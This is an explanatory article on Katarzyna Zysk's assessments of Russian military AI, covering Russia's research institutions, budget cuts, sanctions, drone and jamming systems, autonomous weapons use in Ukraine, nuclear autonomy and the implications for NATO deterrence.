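# Katarzyna Zysk on what Russian military AI means for NATO and Norway

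## Who is Katarzyna Zysk, and how does she describe Russia's military AI effort?

Katarzyna Zysk, a scholar of international relations and contemporary history, is a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies in Oslo, part of the country's Defence University College. She studies Russian military strategy and has written a series of works since 2020 on Russia's defence AI. The term covers artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, command, intelligence, logistics and influence operations. She argues that Russian leaders regard the technology as vital to national security and have set up a large apparatus to develop it, but that the results up to 2023 were mostly gradual improvements to Russia's existing forces.

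Katarzyna Zysk joined the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies in 2007, a year after finishing a doctoral thesis on NATO enlargement. According to her institute staff page, *Katarzyna Zysk*, she was its deputy director from 2017 to 2021 and works in Russian, Polish, Norwegian, French and English. Her fields include Russian doctrine, nuclear and naval strategy, defence innovation and the High North (the European Arctic, including northern Norway, Svalbard and the Barents Sea). Reflecting this background, her writing on AI usually examines what a technology would do for Russia's ability to fight or to deter (to persuade an opponent that an attack would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains), and seldom how a particular algorithm performs.

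Most of her account is in five texts. Her case study of Russia appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, as part of a special issue about defence innovation that she helped to edit. In 2021 she wrote a chapter, "Military R&D, innovation and breakthrough technologies", for Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. In May 2022, three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the NATO Defense College published her policy brief *Is Russia a threat in emerging and disruptive technologies?* "Emerging and disruptive technologies", or EDTs, is NATO's term for new technologies that may change warfare, including AI, autonomy, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. The fullest version of her account is *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study for the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. The same year she wrote a commentary, "Struggling,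 Not Crumbling", for the Royal United Services Institute in London. Two of the five texts predate the 2022 invasion and none is later than 2023, so it matters when each programme's status was reported.

### Hope and fear

Zysk finds two motives behind Russia's military AI effort. One is the hope that breakthrough technologies will offer a shortcut, since Russian leaders admit that matching the United States and NATO weapon for weapon would take a long time with their limited resources. In 2021 President Vladimir Putin argued that AI could bring a qualitative leap in hypersonic weapons, lasers and robotics. Russian leaders also hope AI will help the whole economy. German Gref, head of the state-owned bank Sberbank and a leading figure in Russian AI, predicted in 2022 that AI could add 1 per cent to the country's GDP as early as 2025. Zysk says it is unclear whether such forecasts allowed for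 the damage from the war and sanctions.

The other motive is fear of falling behind rivals. Russian officials worry that an opponent with better AI could exploit new weaknesses and win a conflict before it has openly begun. They also worry that AI could upset the strategic balance, which they would regard as a threat to Russia's existence. In her NATO brief, Zysk reports that they picture the competition as a wave that a nation must ride or be crushed by.

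She concludes from these two motives that Russian leaders see AI as "not a matter of choice, but of necessity". The same idea appears in the title of a 2023 interview with her on the podcast This Means War, *Why military AI development is a necessity not a choice*. The argument depends mainly on fear. If hope were the only motive, the government could cut AI like any other investment when the returns disappointed. But a Russia that gave up on AI would still face the AI of its rivals. Heavy losses in Ukraine strengthen both motives, because they widen the gap that Russian leaders want to close and make it harder to close with more men and tanks.

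Much of the direct evidence for these motives comes from speeches, and Putin has reasons to talk up AI at an AI conference whatever he privately believes. Zysk also infers priorities from what the state has funded, founded and tested, and this is the stronger part of her case.

### What counts as AI

Russian writers distinguish between automation and intellectualisation, which English speakers often treat as one. Automation (*avtomatizatsiya*) covers remote-controlled, automatic and semi-autonomous systems. Intellectualisation (*intellektualizatsiya*) means building in machine learning and related techniques so that a system can adapt, improve itself and make decisions in fast-changing situations.

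Zysk's examples of automation include the Don-2N, a radar station at Sofrino near Moscow. It automatically detects incoming nuclear warheads, passes the information to the launchers of anti-missile interceptors and offers options for action. None of this requires machine learning. Because Soviet engineers built such automatic systems decades ago, Zysk judges Russia further along in automation than in intellectualisation.

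AI and automation are easy to confuse. The Russian defence ministry's military dictionary defines AI broadly enough to include the foundations of any automated control system and the automatic issuing of commands. Zysk, drawing on a Russian news article, lists the Soviet-designed P-700 Granit anti-ship missile under automation but notes that its on-board computer had "AI algorithms". So when a Russian official announces a weapon "with AI", a foreign reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the weapon learns from data or follows a fixed procedure.

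Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are further along the same scale. Zysk calls Russia's position on them ambiguous. Officially, Russia considers the loss of meaningful human control inadmissible, but its diplomats systematically oppose any binding treaty and argue that nobody could define "meaningful" without politicising the question. In July 2022 they told the United Nations that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties because machines don't feel panic or seek revenge. Zysk finds that argument shallow given Russia's systematic targeting of civilians in Ukraine. She also notes that the AI ethics code Russia approved in 2021 is a set of recommendations for civilian use only, and she expects ethical limits to have little effect on military development.

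### Three paths of innovation

In the 2021 Chatham House chapter Zysk sorts Russian military research into three paths:

- upgrading established nuclear and conventional technology, the main effort since the modernisation programme of 2008;
- experimenting with "risky" projects, such as directed-energy weapons, that may fail but could bring a large advantage;
- fitting new technology into established weapons, for instance target recognition for the MiG-35 fighter, which had undergone tests by the time of her 2023 study.

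Most of what Zysk could see by 2021, and again by 2023, was upgrading and integration, which is why she calls it "incremental change". AI here is a force multiplier, meaning that it makes existing forces more effective without adding to their number. She thinks the risky projects could still produce a surprise, because the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict and Russian leaders have shown some willingness to gamble.

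Four years later, Chatham House's *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (2025) described the same pattern less favourably, arguing that Russian industry puts new components into old designs because sanctions and wartime demand leave it few other options. Zysk treats the practice more as a sensible use of limited means. The two readings are compatible, but they lead to different expectations, because an industry that upgrades old weapons by choice can change course more easily than one that has no alternative.

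### A state-led model with borrowed parts

Zysk argues that Russia is an outlier among the major powers because the state still leads military innovation from the top, setting priorities, paying for most of the work and coordinating it. This is a problem because much of the important new technology, above all AI, now comes from commercial firms. Russian leaders have therefore copied the American practice of joint platforms for soldiers, academics and companies, and possibly also the Chinese practice of attaching science parks to military universities. Zysk sees no sign that they considered how differently such platforms might work under Russia's political and legal system.

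The Advanced Research Foundation, founded in 2012, develops new technologies with both civilian and military uses. It started with Soviet-era projects that other organisations had developed, then moved towards AI, uncrewed vehicles and automated decision-making. According to the defence ministry, the foundation had 40 projects running in 2020, 15 of them begun the year before. One is Marker, an uncrewed ground vehicle.

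ERA, a military "technopolis" or research campus at Anapa on the Black Sea, opened in 2018 and works explicitly for the armed forces. It is meant to get inventions into use faster by putting scientists, arms manufacturers and officers in one place. The Kurchatov Institute, best known for nuclear physics, provides the head of research, and firms such as Kalashnikov take part in joint projects. ERA gained its own AI laboratory in September 2019 and has workshops for small runs of prototypes. Conscripts with scientific training do some of the research, in the hope that they will stay on afterwards. The ministry planned to move 20 units of these conscripts to ERA by 2020, but it had moved eight by March 2021, and the number was the same in 2022.

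In 2021 the defence ministry added a department for AI because the ministry had played too small a part in putting the technology to practical use. The department's head, Vasilii Yelistratov, said his staff keep a database of promising technologies, assess them and recommend some to the defence sector. ERA then tests the projects that pass. The need for such screening was already clear in 2014, when the officer then in charge of the ministry's innovation directorate complained that industry had produced many robots without asking what the armed services needed, and that most were useless.

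Russia issued policy documents on military AI as it built the institutions. Two concepts for military robots date from 2014. Putin signed a national AI strategy, which Sberbank had helped to draft, in October 2019, and a revision followed in 2024. The document that deals most directly with combat is a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which the government adopted in July 2022. Its text appears to be secret. Zysk's source for its existence is a Russian diplomat's speech at the United Nations.

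It is harder to tell how well the borrowed parts work. According to the ministry, the innovation directorate had more than 1,200 partner organisations by 2020 and had overseen more than 500 projects by September 2022, with 222 due for completion that year. These figures only measure activity. The 2025 Chatham House paper still treats ERA as the main centre of military AI research, but adds that the arms industry rarely deals with the civilian world, partly because so much is classified and partly because the two sides distrust each other. If that is right, there is much less cooperation within the network of 1,200 partners than its size implies. Money and staff were also short.

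### Command and control

Zysk puts command and control (C2) near the top of Russia's priorities. C2 means the people, procedures and networks through which commanders direct forces. Russian planners want AI to sift the data from sensors in the air, on the ground, at sea, in space and in computer networks, because there is more of it than a staff can sift in time, especially when an attack is already on its way.

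Zysk gives two examples. The National Defence Management Centre, which has run joint command since 2014, reportedly uses AI to collect, select and analyse information and to support decisions. A newer system, ISBU, goes further by assessing the situation on the ground and proposing courses of action to commanders. The armed forces reportedly first tried it in the Tsentr-2019 exercise. "Reportedly" is Zysk's word in both cases, and an exercise shows little about how a system would perform under jamming and fire.

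Wartime experience has since changed the direction. In *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington conclude that Russia has shifted its priority from one comprehensive automated system to software for particular tactical tasks. An earlier tactical network, in production by 2018, had suffered from unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming. In August 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a successor, Svod, with trials in field units due that autumn. The CSIS analysts could not tell whether it was a new design or a reworking of older projects. They also find that under Russian doctrine, AI supports human commanders by interpreting sensor data and making forecasts, while the commanders keep the authority to decide.

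### Uncrewed vehicles

By early 2023 Russia had more than 100 types of uncrewed vehicle at stages ranging from research to service. Zysk takes this number from Russian press reports, and it does not show how many of the vehicles work or how much AI they contain. Their intended tasks include reconnaissance, strike, electronic warfare, mine clearance and anti-submarine work, and developers have shown an interest in swarms. In her study, some of the best-known machines were still in trials. For example, the army planned to take in the Uran-9 tracked combat vehicle for what it called "experimental military service".

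The war made this work more urgent. In December 2022, Putin told the defence ministry's board that improving drones was an "urgent task" for industry in 2023. He argued that the most effective weapons act fast and almost automatically, and he wanted every soldier to receive information from drones. Russia was by then buying drones from Iran.

Drones did become central to the fighting. CSIS researchers quote a senior officer of Russia's uncrewed forces as saying that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of all fire missions. Their use was more a success for automation than for intellectualisation, at least up to mid-2025, when Chatham House still described the deployed systems as remote-controlled by human operators. That may be changing, because a drone needs image recognition to find a target on its own, and the Russian military rates its AI for images and sound at levels 6 to 9 on the nine-level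 scale that engineers use for technical readiness. It rates its AI for text at only 1 to 3.

### Sources and secrecy

Zysk works from open sources: presidential decrees and speeches, the defence ministry's websites, interviews with officials, news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, the business daily Kommersant, and articles by officers in journals such as *Voennaya Mysl'* ("Military Thought"). She also uses Western research, notably from the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States. The Russian state owns several of the Russian outlets, and its defence ministry owns Zvezda, which she cites often.

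Secrecy limits what this method can reveal. Many policy documents and weapons programmes are classified. Russia does not publish what it spends on defence AI, and since AI is a component of almost every new military programme, even an insider might struggle to calculate the total. The authorities also haven't explained in any detail what they have learned in Ukraine. Other analysts face the same problem. CNAS (2024), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, where Zysk belongs to a forum on Russia, also relies on "public statements" for Russian plans to use AI in information and cyber operations.

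Her sources probably also affect her account. Ministry publications describe directorates, strategies and research parks. The CSIS researchers read military journals too, but they also followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where Russian engineers and volunteers discuss their work. They describe an effort that depends far more on civilian programmers solving problems for units at the front.

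## Why does she warn against both overrating and dismissing Russian progress?

Zysk thinks Russia is too short of money, chips and skilled people to lead the world in AI, but still able to build AI that harms its opponents. In her 2023 study, she places Russian defence AI in the "early stages of maturity" because the armed forces had deployed few AI-enabled systems, and she judges that Russia is unlikely to become a global leader under current circumstances. She still expects Russian AI to be a growing problem for NATO countries. Readers will overrate Russia if they take its announced programmes at face value, and dismiss it if they look only at the budget figures.

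### The budget cuts

The Russian state pays for most AI development, so a budget cut does more damage there than in countries where private investors lead. The federal project "Artificial Intelligence", set up to carry out the 2019 national strategy, was to receive 124.8 billion roubles over four years. In August 2020 Russian media reported that this had been cut by 78 per cent, to 27.7 billion. Zysk connects the cut, which came 18 months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to the pandemic and earlier sanctions.

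The government's AI roadmap shrank too. The 2019 version estimated that Russia needed to spend 56.8 billion roubles over four years, or about 14.2 billion a year. The December 2022 version provided about 24.6 billion over seven years, or 3.5 billion a year. The annual figure fell by three-quarters before adjusting for inflation, but part of that fall reflects lowered ambition rather than lost funding, because the 2019 figure was an estimate of need. Planned funding from outside the budget dropped from 334 billion roubles by 2024 to 111 billion by 2030. The forecast for the domestic AI market fell from 160 billion roubles to 14 billion, which may be the worst sign, because a government can restore its own funding fairly quickly but can't so easily create customers.

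The Advanced Research Foundation had similar trouble. Its budget was 3.8 billion roubles in 2013 and 3.3 billion in 2014. The government planned to raise it to 4.5 billion for 2015 and 2016 but cut it by 10 per cent instead, and by 2018 it was 3.4 billion. Zysk compares this with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, which received 3.8 billion dollars in 2022. In euros, DARPA's 2022 budget was about 40 times the foundation's 2013 budget. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the budgets are nine years apart and a rouble buys more research in Moscow than the exchange rate implies, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

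The largest of these cuts were in civilian programmes, and Zysk says it is unclear whether military spending on AI followed the same path. But the government planned to raise the share of the budget spent on defence and security as a whole from 24 per cent in 2022 to about 33 per cent in 2023, or 9.5 trillion roubles. The roadmap's yearly shortfall, about 10.7 billion roubles, is roughly 0.1 per cent of that sum, so the defence ministry could have covered the entire civilian cut without any outsider noticing. There is no evidence that it did, but the civilian figures don't rule it out.

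Later evidence shows that AI remains a priority but does not show how much money it gets. According to Chatham House, total defence spending was set to exceed 6 per cent of GDP in 2025. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that in December 2025 the Kremlin finalised an armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 that would put AI into nuclear forces, air defence, communications and electronic warfare, among other areas. Civilian targets have also risen again. The revised national strategy of 2024 aims for an AI services market of 60 billion roubles a year by 2030, which is still less than half of what the 2019 roadmap expected by 2024, if the two documents count the same things.

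### Sanctions, emigration and weak competition

More money would not solve every problem. Zysk argues that when the state chooses which projects to fund, officials are likely to apply political criteria and pass over the most competitive ideas. Corruption and red tape use up part of what they spend, and poor protection of intellectual property gives inventors less reason to take risks. Western firms left after the invasion, which removed much of the competition that Russian firms had faced. German Gref of Sberbank warned that without competition "there is no innovation". His warning is more credible because his own company stood to gain from weaker rivals.

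Russia was also losing skilled people. Fewer than 1% of Russian graduates had a degree in information or communications technology, according to figures Zysk cites from 2019. Moscow State University, the country's highest-ranked institution for computer science research, fell from 43rd in the world in 2017 to 78th in 2019. Many IT specialists left after the invasion, and more followed when mobilisation began in September 2022. The authorities responded with research funding and easier rules for hiring foreigners. Zysk doubts these measures can make much difference while repression grows and living standards fall.

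New restrictions have since added to the problem. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military technology, argues in World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* that cutting Russians off from international apps and messaging platforms will hinder development over time because the country's high-tech sector is already small.

Sanctions have had a more mixed effect. Most organisations carrying out federal AI projects were under sanctions by 2023, and Nvidia, whose processors power much of the world's AI, had suspended sales to Russia. The Ministry of Digital Development insisted in January 2023 that Russian AI work had not suffered, because most algorithms were open-source and free to download. Zysk called the actual situation "rather bleak".

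The ministry turned out to be partly right about software. CSIS's April 2026 report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russian developers build military applications on foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They use the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek.

The chips also still reach Russia. The same CSIS study examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and other uncrewed systems. Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of them, including 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Zysk asked in 2023 whether China would cushion the loss of Western technology. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the components, though a count by headquarters does not show which countries the goods passed through on the way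 to Russia.

Russia.Post reports that Russia can easily import the chips it needs through the grey market. According to a 2026 policy paper from the business school ESCP, the Russian arms industry now pays more for foreign parts, sometimes gets worse ones and suffers interruptions in production. So sanctions have raised the cost of Russian military AI without stopping it. The extra cost is probably bearable for small drones, which need one modest processor each. Training large models takes far more hardware, so the shortage should hurt more there.

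### Why weakness is not enough to dismiss Russia

The Strategist's *What's happened to Russia's much-vaunted battlefield AI?* describes a widely shared photograph from early in the invasion of a Pantsir-S1 air-defence vehicle stuck in the mud of southern Ukraine. The Pantsir was one of the systems said to use AI, in its case to recognise radio signals. The photograph was good evidence of poor driving or maintenance but not of how well the software worked, so it didn't justify writing off Russian military technology altogether, tempting as that was at the time.

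Zysk warns against dismissing Russia partly because its losses in Ukraine give it more reason to automate. AI also appeals to Russian planners as an asymmetric means, a cheap way to avoid an opponent's strengths and exploit its weaknesses. These are good reasons to expect Russia to pursue military AI, but they don't show that it will succeed, because it also needs engineers and chips.

Her point about combat testing is stronger. Russian officials say the armed forces tried out more than 600 weapons and other equipment in Syria, about 200 of them "next generation". Officials had an interest in advertising those weapons, and Syrian rebels could do little to jam them. Ukraine is a much harder test. Zysk expects operators to gain experience there and a younger generation of soldiers to find the technology easier to use. But she also notes that the Russian military is conservative and must change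 its doctrine as well as its equipment to get the full benefit.

Gradual improvements can also matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming defeats 80 of every 100 drones and that a cheap guidance module cuts this to 60. Twice as many drones now reach their targets, without any scientific breakthrough. An AI component that would look unimpressive in a laboratory can therefore be very useful to an army that uses drones in large numbers.

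Zysk's weakest reason is that Russia could make sudden, non-linear gains. She reports that Russian leaders hope for such gains but does not offer a forecast. The lack of a breakthrough so far can't refute the idea, because one could always come later.

Zysk gives both warnings in the title of her commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) the same year, "Struggling, Not Crumbling". She concedes that Russia's troubles are real but firmly rejects the idea that they are enough to dismiss its ambitions. In the study, she had raised the same question and answered only that current developments "suggest otherwise".

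### Drones with and without AI

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 of Russia's mass use of drones is easily mistaken for evidence of mass use of AI. A pilot can steer an explosive drone by watching its video feed, without any AI. The officer who credited drones with up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions also said that Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day, but CSIS, which quotes him, describes the drones as mostly under human control, with limited autonomy.

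Much of the new battlefield software doesn't need it either. Glaz/Groza, a set of programs by an unknown developer, connects drone crews to artillery. A drone operator using Glaz puts a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz calculates the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which uses stored firing tables to calculate the range, direction and elevation for the guns. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, this cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and the system was fairly widespread by August 2025. In Russian terms this is automation, not intellectualisation, because every step described follows a fixed procedure.

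AI does help when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) reports that Russian forces already use AI to guide attack drones by optical navigation. A drone that navigates by camera needs neither satellite signals nor a radio link, so it can still find its way when both are jammed. A person may still have chosen the target before launch.

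The V2U drone appears to go further. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found an on-board computer powerful enough to run AI software, but no communications equipment through which an operator could control the drones. The missing radio alone would be weak evidence of autonomy, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without one. But the drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. CSIS concludes from this evidence that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

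In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators said no human had picked the drone's final target. A commercial Nvidia minicomputer guided it. If the investigators are right, Russia now has autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Both cases rest on Ukrainian analysis, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising such weapons, although wreckage is harder to slant than a speech. Neither case shows how common these drones are. A few autonomous drones would disprove the claim that Russia can't build them, but would not show that AI now does most of the fighting.

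### Stagnation and adaptation together

The main rival assessments appear to contradict each other. Chatham House describes "innovation stagnation" and finds Russia struggling to build genuinely new and advanced systems. It blames a research base that has kept much of its Soviet structure and is too centralised to respond flexibly. It argues that Russia can only hope to be "good enough" to compete with its rivals. ESCP similarly expects the arms industry to degrade slowly, with no major gains in innovation, even though the government is trying to use ideas from volunteers, front-line units and start-ups.

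CSIS sees more adaptation, finding that the Russian military often trails Ukraine in invention but rapidly scales up what works. An artillery academy now teaches Glaz/Groza as part of its curriculum, and a drone school teaches it in a ten-day course. Hardware can be scaled up in a similar way. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya drone in what CSIS calls a "garage" phase, and the state financed and mass-produced it after it had proved effective in combat.

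Chatham House and CSIS disagree mostly because they are looking at different products. Chatham House mainly assesses an industry that has to design complex new weapons, while CSIS follows cheap drones and software that a small team can change in weeks. An industry can stagnate in designing complex weapons and still produce drones and software in quantity. A weapon that the user expects to lose on its first flight also doesn't need to be very capable to be "good enough".

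CSIS shares much of the pessimism about large systems. It attributes Russia's failure to build a single automated command network more to organisation than to missing technology. Soviet-era research institutes lack the staff and habits for modern software, and developers still gather military requirements largely through paper questionnaires. Russian military scholars estimated in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in systems for managing drones. Relying on volunteers and civilian products also carries risks. In early 2025, someone circulated a version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that Russian troops used for maps, with spyware that sent out users' locations and files.

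Other analysts are less sure that Russian leaders understood the importance of the new technology. Re: Russia argued in July 2026 that Moscow had relied on its larger resources and treated technologies that were transforming the war only as supplements. Zysk, by contrast, describes leaders who regard AI as a necessity. They may well have believed in AI when they spoke at conferences and still relied on numbers at the front. Better technology has not guaranteed success on the ground either. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* describes Russian setbacks up to the beginning of 2026, despite help from China, Iran and North Korea, and asks whether the Russian military can properly use what it receives.

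There is also evidence that Russian forces have improved. Forces News, reporting on a RUSI study, describes how units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators and electronic warfare systems. This is mostly progress in tactics and organisation, but the value of any AI Russia adds later will depend on it.

### Which judgements held

Zysk's judgement of Russia's global rank in AI has held. Russia's own AI strategy names the United States and China as the leading players, and CSIS finds that Russia is not competing with them at the frontier. Her expectation that AI would remain a top priority for Russia and her diagnosis of its state-run research system have also held.

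Her description of deployment as "limited" was fair in early 2023, before Glaz/Groza had reached the troops and before the V2U appeared, but it is now out of date. Her emphasis on state institutions also looks incomplete now. She wrote that the structural problems needed systemic reforms, which were unlikely under the current regime. Those reforms haven't come, but volunteers and private firms have worked around some of the problems at the tactical level. CSIS finds that AI integration works best in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers.

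A country's global rank in AI has also proved a poor measure of the danger it poses. T-invariant points out that Russia lags in supercomputers and large language models, but that many military uses need far less computing power. Russian users can also turn to foreign AI that Russia can't build itself. According to Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, the American developer Anthropic has reported that Russian operators hand whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Three years after Zysk's double caution, Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark whose earlier work Zysk cites, made a very similar point to Meduza, saying that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat for that.

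Zysk's double warning is hard to prove wrong, however, because "early stages", "increasing challenge" and "short and medium term" come without numbers or dates. Almost any outcome between collapse and supremacy would fit them. Some parts can be tested. The warning against overrating Russian progress would be wrong if Russia fielded a working automated command system across its forces, or replaced the American processors in its drones with its own. The government's draft drone strategy has a similar goal to the latter: it calls for domestic electronics and for Russian firms to meet at least 75 per cent of national demand for drones by 2030. The warning against dismissing Russian progress would be wrong if autonomous drones remained rare after several more years of war, or if they hit no more targets under jamming than piloted ones do. Testing this would require figures on how many AI-guided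 drones Russia launches and how often they hit. Russia has been collecting such data since 2025, when the defence ministry began to build a database of drone strikes that links each video to the pilot who flew the mission.

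## What does she conclude for NATO's deterrence, planning and defence innovation?

Zysk concludes that Russia can cause NATO serious trouble without catching up technologically. Russia can use AI to get more out of its existing forces and to attack the networks, satellites and public confidence its opponents depend on. She says much less about what NATO should do in response. Her 2023 study contains no advice for the alliance, and her 2021 Chatham House chapter offers little beyond a caution about how to interpret Russian innovation. A NATO planner would therefore have to infer most of the lessons from these two texts.

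### How a weaker Russia can trouble NATO

Zysk calls Russian AI a force multiplier. Its effect is best judged by comparing a Russian unit that has the new software with the same unit without it, so Russia's ranking behind the United States and China matters little here. For example, an air-defence battery that recognises targets sooner can use the same missiles more effectively. She describes work on AI for air defence, artillery targeting, long-range missiles and aircraft, all of which Russia already has in some form.

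Western forces depend heavily on shared data. Satellites locate targets, and networks carry that information to headquarters and commanders' orders back to the forces. Zysk finds that many Russian programmes aim either to match these capabilities or to undermine them. Undermining them is usually cheaper. Building an equivalent of the American satellite fleet would take Russia many years and a great deal of money, but jamming the signals for the few days that decide a battle might be enough. Civilians rely on some of the same infrastructure, so the damage could reach well beyond the armed forces.

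One of her examples is the RB-109A Bylina, an electronic warfare system that uses AI to choose which signals to jam. The same 2021 Chatham House paper has a chapter on AI, not written by Zysk, that uses news reports to explain how Bylina works. The system identifies targets such as radios, radars and satellites, decides how to suppress them and selects the jamming stations to use. It then sends orders automatically to command posts and individual stations, without disrupting friendly ones. Observers spotted it in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in 2018, and the Russian defence ministry reportedly planned to deliver it to units by 2025.

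Experts quoted in the newspaper *Izvestiya* said that Bylina could make electronic warfare 40 to 50 per cent more efficient. The number means little without a definition of efficiency, and Chatham House reports that some specialists expect no sudden improvement from AI in Russian jamming. NATO would have a problem even without such an improvement, because Russia was already good at jamming and most US and NATO systems rely on satellite communications, GPS and high-bandwidth internet.

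Cyberattacks are another way around NATO's military strength. The Chatham House chapter compares two attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In December 2015 the attackers hit three power companies and needed a separate human operator for each substation. In 2016 malicious code called CRASHOVERRIDE found the circuit-breaker controls and switched them by itself. The code was automation rather than AI, but it shows how much skilled labour AI might save an attacker.

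Zysk reports around 800 Russian cyberattacks in the first five weeks of the 2022 invasion, but Ukraine's preparations, an American military cyber team that had arrived beforehand and a wider international effort limited the damage. NATO members could prepare similarly by securing their networks and arranging outside help before a crisis.

The study does not explain how this would weaken deterrence, but the link is easy to infer. NATO deters Russia partly by convincing it that an attack on a member would fail. For exposed members such as the Baltic states, this depends on the allies recognising an attack and sending help in time. If Russian leaders came to believe, even wrongly, that they could blind or confuse NATO for several days, a quick attack would seem more likely to succeed, and they could start a war.

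### Phone messages to NATO soldiers

Russia has also harassed NATO soldiers through their own phones in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The soldiers were serving in Enhanced Forward Presence, NATO's multinational deployment in its eastern member states. Zysk says Russia has used similar methods in Syria.

The operators use a drone or a ground device that imitates a mobile phone tower. When a soldier's phone connects to it, they can intercept or jam the phone's traffic, or send their own messages. They personalise the messages with information harvested from phones. A soldier might read something apparently compromising about a commander, or discover that the sender knows about his family.

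Threatening messages are meant to frighten soldiers and weaken their trust in their commanders. NATO's superiority in aircraft or tanks offers no protection against them. They are also cheap, and a few of them are very unlikely to trigger Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause.

AI's contribution is less clear. Zysk discusses the case under AI and influence operations, but the steps she describes require only radio equipment, stolen data and someone to write the messages. Her sources include reports from 2017 and 2019, before language models could write convincing personal messages in bulk. Today AI could probably search the stolen data and write to each soldier in his own language, which is the slowest part of the work. A small team might then be able to harass a whole brigade.

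The evidence of AI in other influence operations is firmer. Zysk reports that Russia has used it to generate text, images and fake users for social media, and she cites the deepfake video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to call on Ukraine to surrender. Private threats to soldiers may be harder to counter than a fake speech, because a president can publicly deny the speech, while a soldier may tell nobody about the threat.

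### Autonomy in nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are one field in which Russia is already strong. Zysk finds that Russia pursues autonomy in this field to make its nuclear forces more credible. Its priorities are faster decisions, better protection of its nuclear forces, and weapons that can get past missile defences.

Poseidon, for example, is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead. Missile defences cannot stop it because it travels under water. Radio signals barely penetrate deep water, so it would have to navigate by itself for most of a long journey. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is also meant to evade missile defences. Zysk reports elements of AI and autonomy in the guidance of the Sarmat intercontinental missile and the air-launched Kinzhal too, but she does not explain what they do, and missiles could steer themselves long before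 machine learning.

These weapons do not necessarily make nuclear war more likely, because a government confident that its weapons would get through has less reason to fire them early. Faster decision-making looks more dangerous. Software that filters warnings and recommends options saves leaders time but can pass on errors they have no time to check. In her Chatham House chapter, Zysk expects algorithms to shape human decisions more and more. She names this as an area where Russian military development could become disruptive after years of gradual change.

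### Hypersonic missiles and crisis stability

Zysk's most detailed stability argument is about hypersonic missiles and does not depend on AI. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. In the Chatham House chapter, she argues that they could endanger crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first.

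If NATO detected the launch of a dual-capable missile during a crisis, it couldn't tell whether the warhead was conventional or nuclear. It also couldn't be sure of the target, because a manoeuvring missile can turn towards a different one late in its flight, while a traditional ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path. Zysk adds that defence against such missiles would probably be prohibitively expensive, which favours the attacker. NATO might therefore want to destroy the launchers before Russia could use them, and Russia, expecting this, might want to fire first.

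Zysk qualifies the argument by noting that hypersonic missiles are no faster than existing ballistic missiles and that conventional sensors can detect them for most of their flight. She wrote in 2021 that Russia's hypersonic cruise missiles improved on its existing weapons, even if they did not fundamentally change the strategic situation.

NATO would need different remedies for uncertainty about a missile's target and uncertainty about its warhead. Better sensors could help to work out where the missile is heading, but they would not reveal whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, even if the missile were slow. Only Russia could remove that doubt, for instance by keeping nuclear and conventional missiles visibly apart.

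### Why arms control offers little help

Zysk opens her 2022 brief for the NATO Defense College by saying that emerging technologies are likely to affect deterrence, strategic stability and arms control. The problem for arms control is especially clear with autonomous weapons, since Russia endorses meaningful human control in principle but opposes any binding limit.

By accepting the principle of meaningful human control, Russia avoids having to defend weapons that nobody controls, but it leaves "meaningful" undefined, so the principle rules nothing out. Russia also holds that responsibility for the use of such a weapon lies with its operator or its "programming", although a program cannot be punished in court. Zysk sees a practical motive for this position, since restrictions could slow Russian AI development and leave the country behind in the technological race.

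A treaty would be hard to enforce even if Russia wanted one. Inspectors can count missiles and launchers, but a drone that needs its operator's approval to attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. NATO planners would be wise to assume that no treaty will restrain Russian autonomous weapons in the near future. The evidence from Ukraine that Russia has already used such weapons strengthens the case for that assumption.

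### What she advises and what follows from her findings

Zysk's clearest advice is about how to interpret Russian innovation. In the Chatham House chapter, she says it would be "misleading" to assume that Russia will simply keep mirroring its competitors, because its experiments may lead to different weapons or different ways of using them. She also says it is worth watching whether the defence ministry can coordinate its large network of partners. Both points would be as useful to scholars as to NATO planners.

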